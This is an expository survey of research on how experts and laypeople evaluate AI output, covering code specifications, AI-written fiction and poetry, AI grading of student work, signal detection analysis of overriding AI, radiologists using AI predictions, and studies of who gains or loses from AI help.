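As reading every line becomes impractical, programmers can put more of their knowledge into the specification, which describes what the code must do. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) studied recordings of people programming by conversation with an AI and found that their expertise had moved from writing code to directing and evaluating it. For the profile function, a good specification would include the sentence "Users may change only their own profile". Writing that sentence takes the same knowledge as noticing the missing check, but a programmer can turn the sentence once into a test that runs after every change, including changes she has no time to read.

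A specification matters most when a reviewer can't tell from the code alone what is right. In small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook errors planted in Python functions, such as a search that stopped one step early. When the errors broke the conventions of a particular field, AI reviewers' catch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. For instance, code that calculates interest on a 365-day year looks sensible unless the reviewer knows that the contract uses a 360-day year.

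Programmers often ask the AI that wrote the code to write the tests too. These tests are useful for catching slips, because the computer actually runs the code, but they are poor at catching misunderstandings of the task, because the AI may also get the expected answers wrong. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review that draws partly on reports from companies selling code-checking tools, concludes that AI-written tests tend to confirm the code the AI has just produced and catch fewer faults than tests written by people.

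Suppose an AI writes 100 functions and gets 10 wrong, 4 because of slips and 6 because it misunderstood the request. A specialist's tests, written from the specification, catch 80% of both kinds, so 2 wrong functions pass. The AI's own tests catch 80% of the slips and none of the misunderstandings, so about 7 pass. In both cases, the programmer sees only that every function she kept passed its tests.

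Asking the same AI a different question can still help. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked AI models to review the security of 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved insecure. The models flagged 70 of them (79%). Because all 89 were insecure, this result also doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag secure code.

Programmers can measure a set of tests the same way they would measure a human reviewer, by seeding errors. In mutation testing, they deliberately damage working code and see whether any test fails. For example, they might restore the line in the corrected profile function that accepts the user number sent by the browser. If the only test has Ana edit her own profile, it will still pass, and the programmers will know they need another test.

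## Judging AI writing and AI grades for student work

There is no test for whether a short story is good, as there is for whether a website lets users change one another's profiles. Later events don't settle the question either, since sales and prizes only reflect more people's opinions. So we have to decide what counts as an error in AI writing before asking whether experts catch more errors.

Suppose a museum asks an AI for an 80-word label to hang beside a painting. The AI dates the painting to 1654 instead of 1645, writes 120 words, and ends with a line about light that "whispers of eternity". The date is a factual mistake that a curator can look up. The length breaks a stated standard, which anyone can check by counting the words. The last line is a matter of taste. The curator may find it embarrassing while a visitor finds it moving, and they can't look up who is right.

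People tend to agree more about facts than about taste. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), annotators marked the faults they saw in news articles ("slop" is a common term for low-quality AI text). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.76 on factual faults, 0.51 on structure and 0.20 on tone. There were few annotators, and another common measure of agreement gives much lower figures, but on both measures agreement was highest on facts and lowest on tone.

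Trained readers can agree on some questions of taste. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from earlier research, including a set of tests in which experts passed or failed short stories on various criteria. Their agreement was 0.66 on theme and 0.44 on voice, but only 0.27 on coherence. Among seven people who rated the quality of arguments, agreement was at most 0.22.

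### Trained and ordinary readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the two kinds of reader directly. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate (MFA) programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. Three AI models from 2024 got the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work and a description of what should happen in the passage.

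The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from the United States and Britain then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage or, with the author's real passage in front of them, the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own passages.

The researchers also ran the contest with versions of GPT-4o tuned on particular authors. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and tuned a separate model on each author's books. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's passage and how much they agreed with one another, with agreement again on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1.

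| Readers and question | Chose AI, before tuning | Agreement | Chose AI, after tuning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Ordinary readers, quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
| MFA writers, closeness to style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Ordinary readers, closeness to style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

The paper reports most of these results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look more extreme than they were. For example, the odds ratio of 0.13 for quality before tuning means that experts chose the AI about 27% of the time.

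Before tuning, the experts clearly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers slightly preferred the AI's. The experts also agreed with one another far more. On quality, two experts would have picked the same passage about 77% of the time and two ordinary readers about 55%, compared with 50% by chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz with a similar result for ordinary readers. Of more than 86,000 people who compared human and AI passages, 54% preferred the AI's.

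After tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. One explanation is that the experts had been reacting to habits of AI prose, such as clichés, that tuning removed. An AI-detection program recognised 97% of the AI passages before tuning and 3% afterwards. Before tuning, the experts disliked passages that the program easily recognised, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After tuning, it accounted for almost none.

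The tuned models probably wrote better passages by the experts' own standards. The experts agreed with one another more on quality, and they would have agreed less if they could no longer tell good passages from bad and were guessing.

The contest was harder for the human writers than ordinary writing. They were imitating someone else, and they had 20 samples, while the tuned models had trained on everything the author had published. A 450-word passage also leaves no room for plot. The tuned models were tested on only 30 of the original 50 authors, so the choice of authors could explain some of the change.

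### What the experts noticed

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that the experts and a group of 131 ordinary readers gave for their choices. (They report that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs before tuning. This is higher than the 73% implied by the table because they count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair.)

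Ordinary readers tended to prefer passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, quoted particular lines more often, and discussed how the narrator's point of view shaped the meaning. For instance, two experts who judged the same imitation of Annie Ernaux independently picked out the same detail. In both passages, a poor narrator watches a rich girl in a restaurant. One passage says that everyone could see the narrator was working class, while the other mentions that the narrator didn't yet know what yogurt was. Both experts preferred the yogurt detail because it lets the reader infer the difference in class.

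Ease of reading is a surface cue that can mislead someone who is supposed to apply a stated standard. One ordinary reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so the complaint is evidence that the imitation matched his style. If the reader was judging quality instead, the complaint can't be wrong in the same way, since plenty of people dislike Wallace for his long sentences.

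### The older results on poetry

An earlier study of poetry also found that ordinary readers preferred AI writing. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, showed non-experts poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. The readers were more likely to think a person had written the AI's poems than the poets' poems, and they rated the AI's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. They correctly identified whether a poem was by a person or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025). Porter and Machery suggest that the AI's poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

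Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of 230 people who had rated each poem before guessing whether a person or an AI wrote it. They rated the AI's poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human poems 4.18. With each extra point, readers were about 11.5 percentage points more likely to think that a person had written the poem, whoever had written it. The link was just as strong among people who write poetry. Readers may therefore take enjoyment as a sign of human authorship, which misleads them when they enjoy an AI's poem.

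Having some literary education doesn't seem to help people tell AI poems from human ones either. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates read poems by established poets and by an AI that had been through a poetry workshop. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human.

Recognising a poem's author and judging its quality are separate skills. A reader who mistakes an AI's poem for a person's may still be right that it is good. When the researchers told the 28 MFA writers who had written the passages, the writers received outcome feedback on authorship but not on quality. Even so, in interviews with 21 of them, many said they had lost confidence in their judgment after learning that they had sometimes preferred the AI. One planned to start running all her students' work through AI detectors, although the detector in the experiment missed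 nearly all of the tuned passages. The interviews concentrated on pairs that the AI had won, so they probably made the AI look more dominant than it was.

### Real quality or a guild's taste

One explanation for the gap between experts and ordinary readers is that the experts see faults that are really there. The computer scientist Ernest Davis takes this view of the poems in his reply to Porter and Machery, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), where he rejects the idea that readers' ratings show the poems were any good. Clichés are the best case for this view. A phrase becomes a cliché through overuse, and a reader can recognise it only if she has met it many times before, so someone who reads little poetry may find it fresh. Wide reading works here like the neonatal nurses' experience of earlier infants, because it supplies the cases that make a cue informative.

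On the other view, the experts agree because they share a professional taste. They trained in similar programmes, and one told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that students arrive having "the same canon". Another compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness that MFA programmes encourage. If so, their agreement is weak evidence of quality because their judgments aren't independent.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) develops a version of this view. It criticises earlier research for assuming that all readers share one standard and treating their disagreements as noise. Instead, it describes each kind of reader by how much weight they give to different features of a text. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short stories in Spanish, found that literary experts gave more weight to form and tradition, while enthusiastic readers gave more weight to readability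 and emotion.

The tuning experiment rules out the simplest form of the guild theory, in which experts favour human writers regardless of the writing. The experts didn't know who had written each passage, and they switched to preferring the AI passages once the models were tuned. But the tuned models learned from prize-winning authors whom such programmes admire, so the experiment doesn't show whether they learned good writing or what the guild likes.

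Someone deciding whose opinion to ask for may not need to settle this. If she is sending a story to a literary magazine, MFA-trained readers are a good guide to whether it will be accepted, because the editors probably share their standards. If she is writing a newsletter for a general audience, their dislike of an AI draft is weaker evidence. A handful of subscribers might tell her more, but one or two would not be enough because ordinary readers agree so little.

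### AI grades

Grading student work is partly a matter of taste, but schools usually limit this by publishing criteria, so a teacher can check whether an AI's grade follows them. She needs to look at the mark for each criterion as well as the total, because errors on separate criteria can cancel out and leave the total looking reasonable. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which AI and human marks for whole essays were fairly close on average, but marks for individual criteria differed considerably.

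Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a wrong grade when the criteria leave almost no room for taste. They recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece with an average of about 20 years' teaching experience. Each teacher saw a student's five-part answer in a suitable subject, a list stating which parts were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

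For about half the teachers, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Within each group, the researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

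| The grade of 5 was | Gap with "colleague" label | Gap with "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the teachers left 22% more of the unfairness in place if they thought the grade came from an AI. That figure is adjusted for the teachers' age, subject, region and other factors. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, although the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But an analysis of both groups together found that the label mattered significantly more for harsh grades.

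The label's effect was small compared with the teachers' general failure to correct the grades. The 5 was three points off, and the teachers' grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, so about half of the error remained even when they thought a colleague had made it. Leniency can't explain this, because it would have brought their grades closer to the 8 as well as further from the 2. More likely, the 5 pulled their grades towards it. The experiment didn't include a group that saw no suggested grade, which would have shown how strong this effect was.

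### Why knowing the right grade wasn't enough

To correct the grade, the teachers only had to count the correct parts and give two points for each. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether teachers act on the information they have, and provides little evidence about whether they can find an AI's mistakes. Some of the teachers who checked AI ratings of teaching videos also spotted a bad rating without changing their own. A catch rate measured by asking experts to flag errors may therefore overstate how many errors they would correct.

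Goulas and colleagues argue that if experts leave such visible errors uncorrected, they are even less likely to catch subtle ones. This is plausible, but a teacher who has to read an essay closely to grade it may rely less on a suggested mark than one glancing at a list. The researchers accept that ambiguity could make teachers rely on the suggestion either more or less.

It is also unclear why the AI label mattered. After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, fairness and three other qualities. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read an AI's strictness as competence, and the paper estimates that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh grades. But the paper is inconsistent, because it reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both situations, and then explains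 the effect by saying that the AI label went with higher perceived ability. Since the ratings came after the grades, teachers may also have been justifying the grades they had just given. It does seem clear that a low opinion of AI didn't protect them. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust did not make the teachers more vigilant.

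More years of teaching made no significant difference. The AI label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among teachers who were older, had only a first degree, taught science or mathematics, or felt less confident with technology. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Humanities teachers' usual work involves more judgment, which might make them readier to accept another opinion, but in this task they had the same kind of list as everyone else. If the difference is real, they may have applied a habit from grading essays to an addition problem.

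The experiment has other limits. All the teachers worked in Greece, and each graded one invented case in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, with no consequences for real students. The experiment included no non-teachers for comparison, so it can't show whether teaching experience helped. Because every suggested grade was wrong, it also can't show how often teachers overrule an AI's grade when it is right.

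Later experiments should fill some of these gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* is a registered plan, from some of the same researchers, to test whether context and explanations change how teachers use suggested grades. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) plan to compare teachers who grade without AI, with AI but no training, and with both AI and training.

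Schools could prevent the mistake in the Greek experiment more easily by having ordinary software add up the marks on the list. Teachers would then spend their time on criteria that a program can't settle by addition, such as how well an essay argues its case. Their expertise would be more useful there, but it would be much harder to show that they had used it well.

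## When experts reject AI output that was right

An expert who correctly overrules an AI may have spotted its mistake, or she may overrule it so often that some of the answers she rejects are bound to be wrong. The Greek grading experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations because every grade the teachers saw was wrong. To distinguish them, a study also has to show people correct answers and count how many they reject.

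### Discrimination and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's discrimination, which is how well she can tell wrong answers from right ones, from her threshold, which is how suspicious she must be to flag an answer. Suppose wrong answers make her more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so some right answers look worse to her than some wrong ones. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones. Her discrimination depends on how far apart the two groups are, and moving the threshold doesn't change that.

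If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between them in standard deviations is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where h is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 10% becomes −1.28). A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The experts who checked marks for teaching videos caught 44% of the seeded errors and flagged 10% of the right marks, which gives a d′ of 1.13. The table shows what someone with the same discrimination would catch at other thresholds.

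| False-alarm rate (f) | Catch rate (h) | h − f |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 61% | 0.41 |
| 40% | 81% | 0.41 |

The simpler measure h − f changes with the threshold, so d′ is fairer for comparing people who differ in how suspicious they are.

A second reviewer might also catch 44% of wrong answers but flag 40% of right ones. If each reviewer checks 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, both catch 4.4 errors on average, but the first rejects 9 right answers and the second rejects 36. The second reviewer's d′ is only 0.10. Both reviewers would get the same score in a study that showed them only wrong answers.

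### Tutors who were only more suspicious

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people from a survey site judged messages praising a student who had solved a maths problem. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, so "good job" is not enough. Everyone first took a short lesson on this. They judged some messages alone and others after seeing a verdict from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. In the table, a person "rejects" a verdict if their final answer differs from it. The figures with AI are averages over four ways of presenting the verdict.

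| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (h) | 30% | 20% |
| Right verdicts rejected (f) | 18% | 11% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The tutors rejected 50% more wrong verdicts than the non-tutors, but they also rejected more right ones. They were no better at telling the two apart, only more willing to reject. At these rates, the tutors' extra suspicion would help only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict.

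Chen and colleagues describe this as experts relying too little on AI, perhaps because they were confident in their own expertise. But the tutors were no better than the others at judging praise without AI, and their average age was 22. The experiment therefore shows how people with a relevant job but no advantage at the task respond to AI, and it provides little evidence about people who are better at the task.

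Seeing the verdicts also seems to have made everyone worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Without AI, people's answers conflicted with about half of the wrong verdicts they would have seen and about a quarter of the right ones, a d′ of roughly 0.65. Written explanations made people accept more verdicts, both right and wrong, without significantly improving accuracy, so in signal detection terms they mostly changed the threshold for accepting a verdict.

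### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good AI

Radiologists have an advantage over laypeople, but they can also fail to use good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

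The AI agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history cut their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. The AI never saw that history, so the radiologists had useful information it lacked and were right not to copy it every time.

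Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

odds after seeing the AI = (AI's evidence)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should change the odds of disease. Both powers would be 1 for someone who gave both sources full weight, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

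Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The AI's estimate is also 50%, which taken alone would raise the odds ninefold. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, the combined probability would be 90%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and she should stay at 50%. A radiologist who underweighted the AI as the model describes would go to about 64%. Underweighting protects her from most of the double counting here, but it also makes her underuse the AI's evidence when it detects something she missed.

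Double counting can move her estimate the wrong way. Suppose the AI usually gives a probability of 70% for scans with a shadow like this, but this time it gives 30%. She raises her estimate because 30% is well above the 10% base rate, when she should lower it because 30% is low for a scan with this shadow. The researchers estimate that the AI's prediction, taken alone, pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases seeing it made the radiologists less accurate. They also prove that underweighting alone could reduce the AI's benefit but never cause harm. In the experiment, the AI helped when it confidently predicted that a condition was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

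The AI was an academic system from 2019, so the exact weights may not carry over to current products. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), he describes the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

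Knowing how reliable their own judgment is may help experts decide when to accept AI output. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data on the same 227 radiologists over a wider set of 15 findings, on which AI raised average accuracy slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from using it. A match one standard deviation closer went with an extra gain of about half a percentage point. The link disappears under some other measures of confidence and may not be causal. It is plausible, though, because a radiologist deciding whether to defer to the AI has to compare its reliability with her own.

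### Rejections in a working hospital

Hospital records show how often radiologists reject an AI's findings, but they seldom show who was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots an AI tool flagged in their first year with it, and 12% in the second. The drop could reflect justified trust or habit, as could the rise in programmers' approval of coding agents' work over time.

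Experts with very different habits can also reject AI output at the same rate. Radiologists who opened few of the AI's alerts and those who opened the most both agreed with 81% of the clots it flagged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some were bypassing the AI and others were examining its findings closely. If so, the close examiners probably rejected more of the wrong flags, but agreement rates can't confirm this. Radiologists' experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI.

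Follow-up scans give a little outcome feedback. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of these second scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot, so radiologists may have been wrong to override the AI in some of these cases. But patients may have been treated between scans, and only 3.8% came back for a second one, so this is weak evidence about the rest.

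### Errors on a different task

People may also reject right answers because the AI was wrong about something else. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people played a farmer predicting how much water two invented crops needed. The researchers gave them a simple rule that worked well for one crop. The other crop was harder to predict, and they had to find their own rule for it. They could make each prediction themselves or leave it to an AI.

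When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people gave it the easier crop less often, even though its predictions there were still the best possible. When it instead failed on the easier crop, where people could judge it well, they gave it more of the harder predictions. The participants were ordinary online workers whose "expertise" was a rule they had just read, so the size of the effect among professionals is unknown.

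One error can reasonably make an expert doubt some of an AI's other answers. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a case has reason to doubt its next citation, but much less reason to doubt its arithmetic or its summary of a document she gave it. If she distrusts those too, she will probably reject some good answers.

### Noticing without revising

Even when experts can tell good output from bad, their decisions may not show it. In the teaching-video study, Dong and colleagues found that experts' agreement ratings distinguished the AI's correct marks from seeded errors with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. But the experts changed their own marks in only 21% of the 312 ratings where the AI's mark was a seeded error, and in 17% of the 960 where it was correct. Someone who looked only at these changes would conclude that the experts could hardly tell the two apart.

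An expert who left her mark unchanged may still have judged the AI's suggestion correctly. These experts had marked the videos beforehand, so they could ignore a suggestion they recognized as bad, and a right suggestion may have matched the mark they had already given. Seeing the AI's comments reduced the average difference between the experts' marks and the reference from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But flagging a bad answer doesn't protect anyone if the AI's answer is used anyway, and an expert who agrees with the AI but keeps her own worse answer gains nothing from it.

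### How much suspicion is worth having

Experts lose little by ignoring a weak AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, gave 103 teams of researchers seven hours to rerun the analysis in a published social-science study and look for errors in its code and data. Some teams worked without AI and some used ChatGPT freely. The rest had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article or the code themselves.

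| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The teams without AI found the most major errors, and the number of false reports did not differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that the teams without AI were better at telling real errors from false ones, but the comparison with the AI-assisted teams is imprecise. After adjustment, the AI-assisted teams made an estimated 0.36 fewer false reports per team than the teams without AI, against an average of 0.68 across all teams. They may therefore have found fewer major errors partly because they were more reluctant to report anything. The contest used GPT-4 and its immediate successors in 2024. Current models are far better at this kind of work, so the results for the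 AI-led teams are out of date.

As an AI improves, experts start to reject more right answers than wrong ones. An expert who flags 44% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones reaches this point when the AI is right about 81% of the time. This assumes that the expert's rates stay the same as the AI improves, although a better AI's errors may be harder to catch.

| AI wrong | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Right answers rejected | Rejected per error caught |
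|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 80 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 44 | 90 | 2 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 99 | 22.5 |

If overriding a wrong answer corrects it, overriding a right answer makes it wrong, and the correction and the error matter equally, the expert's overrides improve the results only when the AI is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Below that rate, she should raise her threshold for overriding.

The best threshold follows from a simple rule. Let L be how many times likelier an answer is to look this suspicious if it is wrong than if it is right. With an error rate of e, she should reject the answer when

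L > (1 − e)/e × (cost of rejecting a right answer) / (cost of accepting a wrong one)

If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, an expert should reject an answer only when the evidence she sees against it is sufficiently more likely to arise if the answer is wrong than if it is right. That ratio must exceed 9 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 99 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Knowing the subject helps her judge the ratio but not the AI's error rate, which she would ordinarily learn from outcome feedback. Without that feedback, she may go on using a threshold that suited last year's AI.

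Rare errors can be the serious ones, which can justify rejecting more answers. At a 1% error rate, if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, an expert should reject an answer only when it looks at least 99 times as much like a wrong answer as a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is 100 times as bad, that threshold drops to about 1, and she should reject anything that looks at least as much like a wrong answer as a right one. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from radiologists' decisions that radiologists typically treat a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which is a much smaller difference.

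When the consequences are serious, rejecting an AI's answer can be more dangerous than accepting it. According to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, a clot in the lungs kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. That is a strong reason to double-check an AI that finds no clot, but when it does find one, wrongly rejecting its answer is the more dangerous mistake. The radiologists in their study accepted 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. That could still be sensible if the negative results were right much more often, which is likely when most patients scanned have no clot.

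An expert can also flag an answer without rejecting it. If she sends doubtful answers to a colleague, a false alarm takes up the colleague's time but leaves the right answer intact. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the expert in the table would send about 103 of every 1,000 answers for a second look, and four or five of them would contain an error. Checking that many answers would be worth the time for lung scans but not for restaurant opening hours.

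## Who gains from AI help, and who loses when it is wrong

In some early experiments, weaker workers gained the most from AI. Economists call this skill-leveling, a narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger workers when both use AI. In other experiments, AI made good workers worse or left the weakest further behind. Much of the difference between these results depends on how often the AI was right and whether people could tell when it was wrong.

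### Where AI narrowed the gap

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang paid 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to do two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). After the first task, they had half the participants sign up for ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, and let them use it for the second. People in the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

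ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The correlation between people's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. With ChatGPT, people who had low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high grades kept them, and both groups saved time.

The gap between strong and weak writers shrank largely because people handed in ChatGPT's work. A third of those offered it said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and those who did edit spent about three minutes on it. Their work earned no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output, so their skill had little effect on the result. Relying on ChatGPT worked well because the tasks didn't require precise facts. If it had made a serious mistake, both groups would probably have handed it in.

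Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a similar pattern in an ordinary workplace, among 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. An AI built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Access to it raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among less skilled agents. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The study was not a randomised experiment, because the company introduced the AI in stages and managers chose who got it first. However, a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

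The AI let weaker and newer agents use methods that others had taken months to learn. Its developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers, who tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution. Agents with two months' experience and the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. The best agents had little to gain because many of the suggestions came from people like them.

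Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the AI made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. This probably helped new agents, because they saw less of its weakest advice, which they would have struggled to judge.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are long out of date, so the sizes of these gains are history. But newer studies also find leveling:

- *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined a tool that writes cover letters. Workers whose earlier letters had been one standard deviation better than average at addressing the particular job gained less than half as much from it as average writers did.
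- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI raised productivity more among less educated participants.
- *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'.
- Martin found that among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate ones gained more from AI.

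### When consultants got a case the AI couldn't solve

The best-known evidence that AI can also do harm comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran it in 2023 with GPT-4 and reported it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Each consultant first did a task without AI, as a measure of their skill.

About half of the consultants then developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing designs and drafting a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 did such work well. Average quality rose from 4.4 out of 10 without AI to 5.7 with it, and those who had started in the bottom half gained the most.

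The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They got a spreadsheet that seemed complete, and notes from interviews with company insiders that contained details needed to read it correctly. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted everything in. Some of the consultants with GPT-4 also got a short course on how to use it.

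| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 were faster than those without it, but more of them were wrong. Graders who hadn't been told the right answer found the AI users' arguments more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who reads only the final memo is in a similar position and would probably conclude that AI had improved the team's work.

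The course didn't help people notice that GPT-4 was wrong. Those who took it did worst, though the difference between them and the people who used GPT-4 without the course could be due to chance.

In the brand case, consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand, while tenure made no clear difference to quality in the shoe tasks. This suggests that the brand case needed more experience. But the 12-point estimate pools consultants with and without AI, so it doesn't show that experienced consultants were better at resisting bad advice.

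The experiment is evidence that capable people, doing familiar work with bonuses and promotions partly at stake, can do worse with an AI than without one. It can't show how often AI misleads consultants today, because the researchers designed its single case to make the AI fail. That model is now more than three years old, and current models may well solve the case.

### When weak businesses took weak advice

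In Kenya, AI advice seems to have widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food shops and internet cafés. Half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others got business training guides, which people rarely use.

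The AI adviser had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing better than the median improved by about 15%, while the others did about 8% worse. Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, reports a later estimate that the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse.

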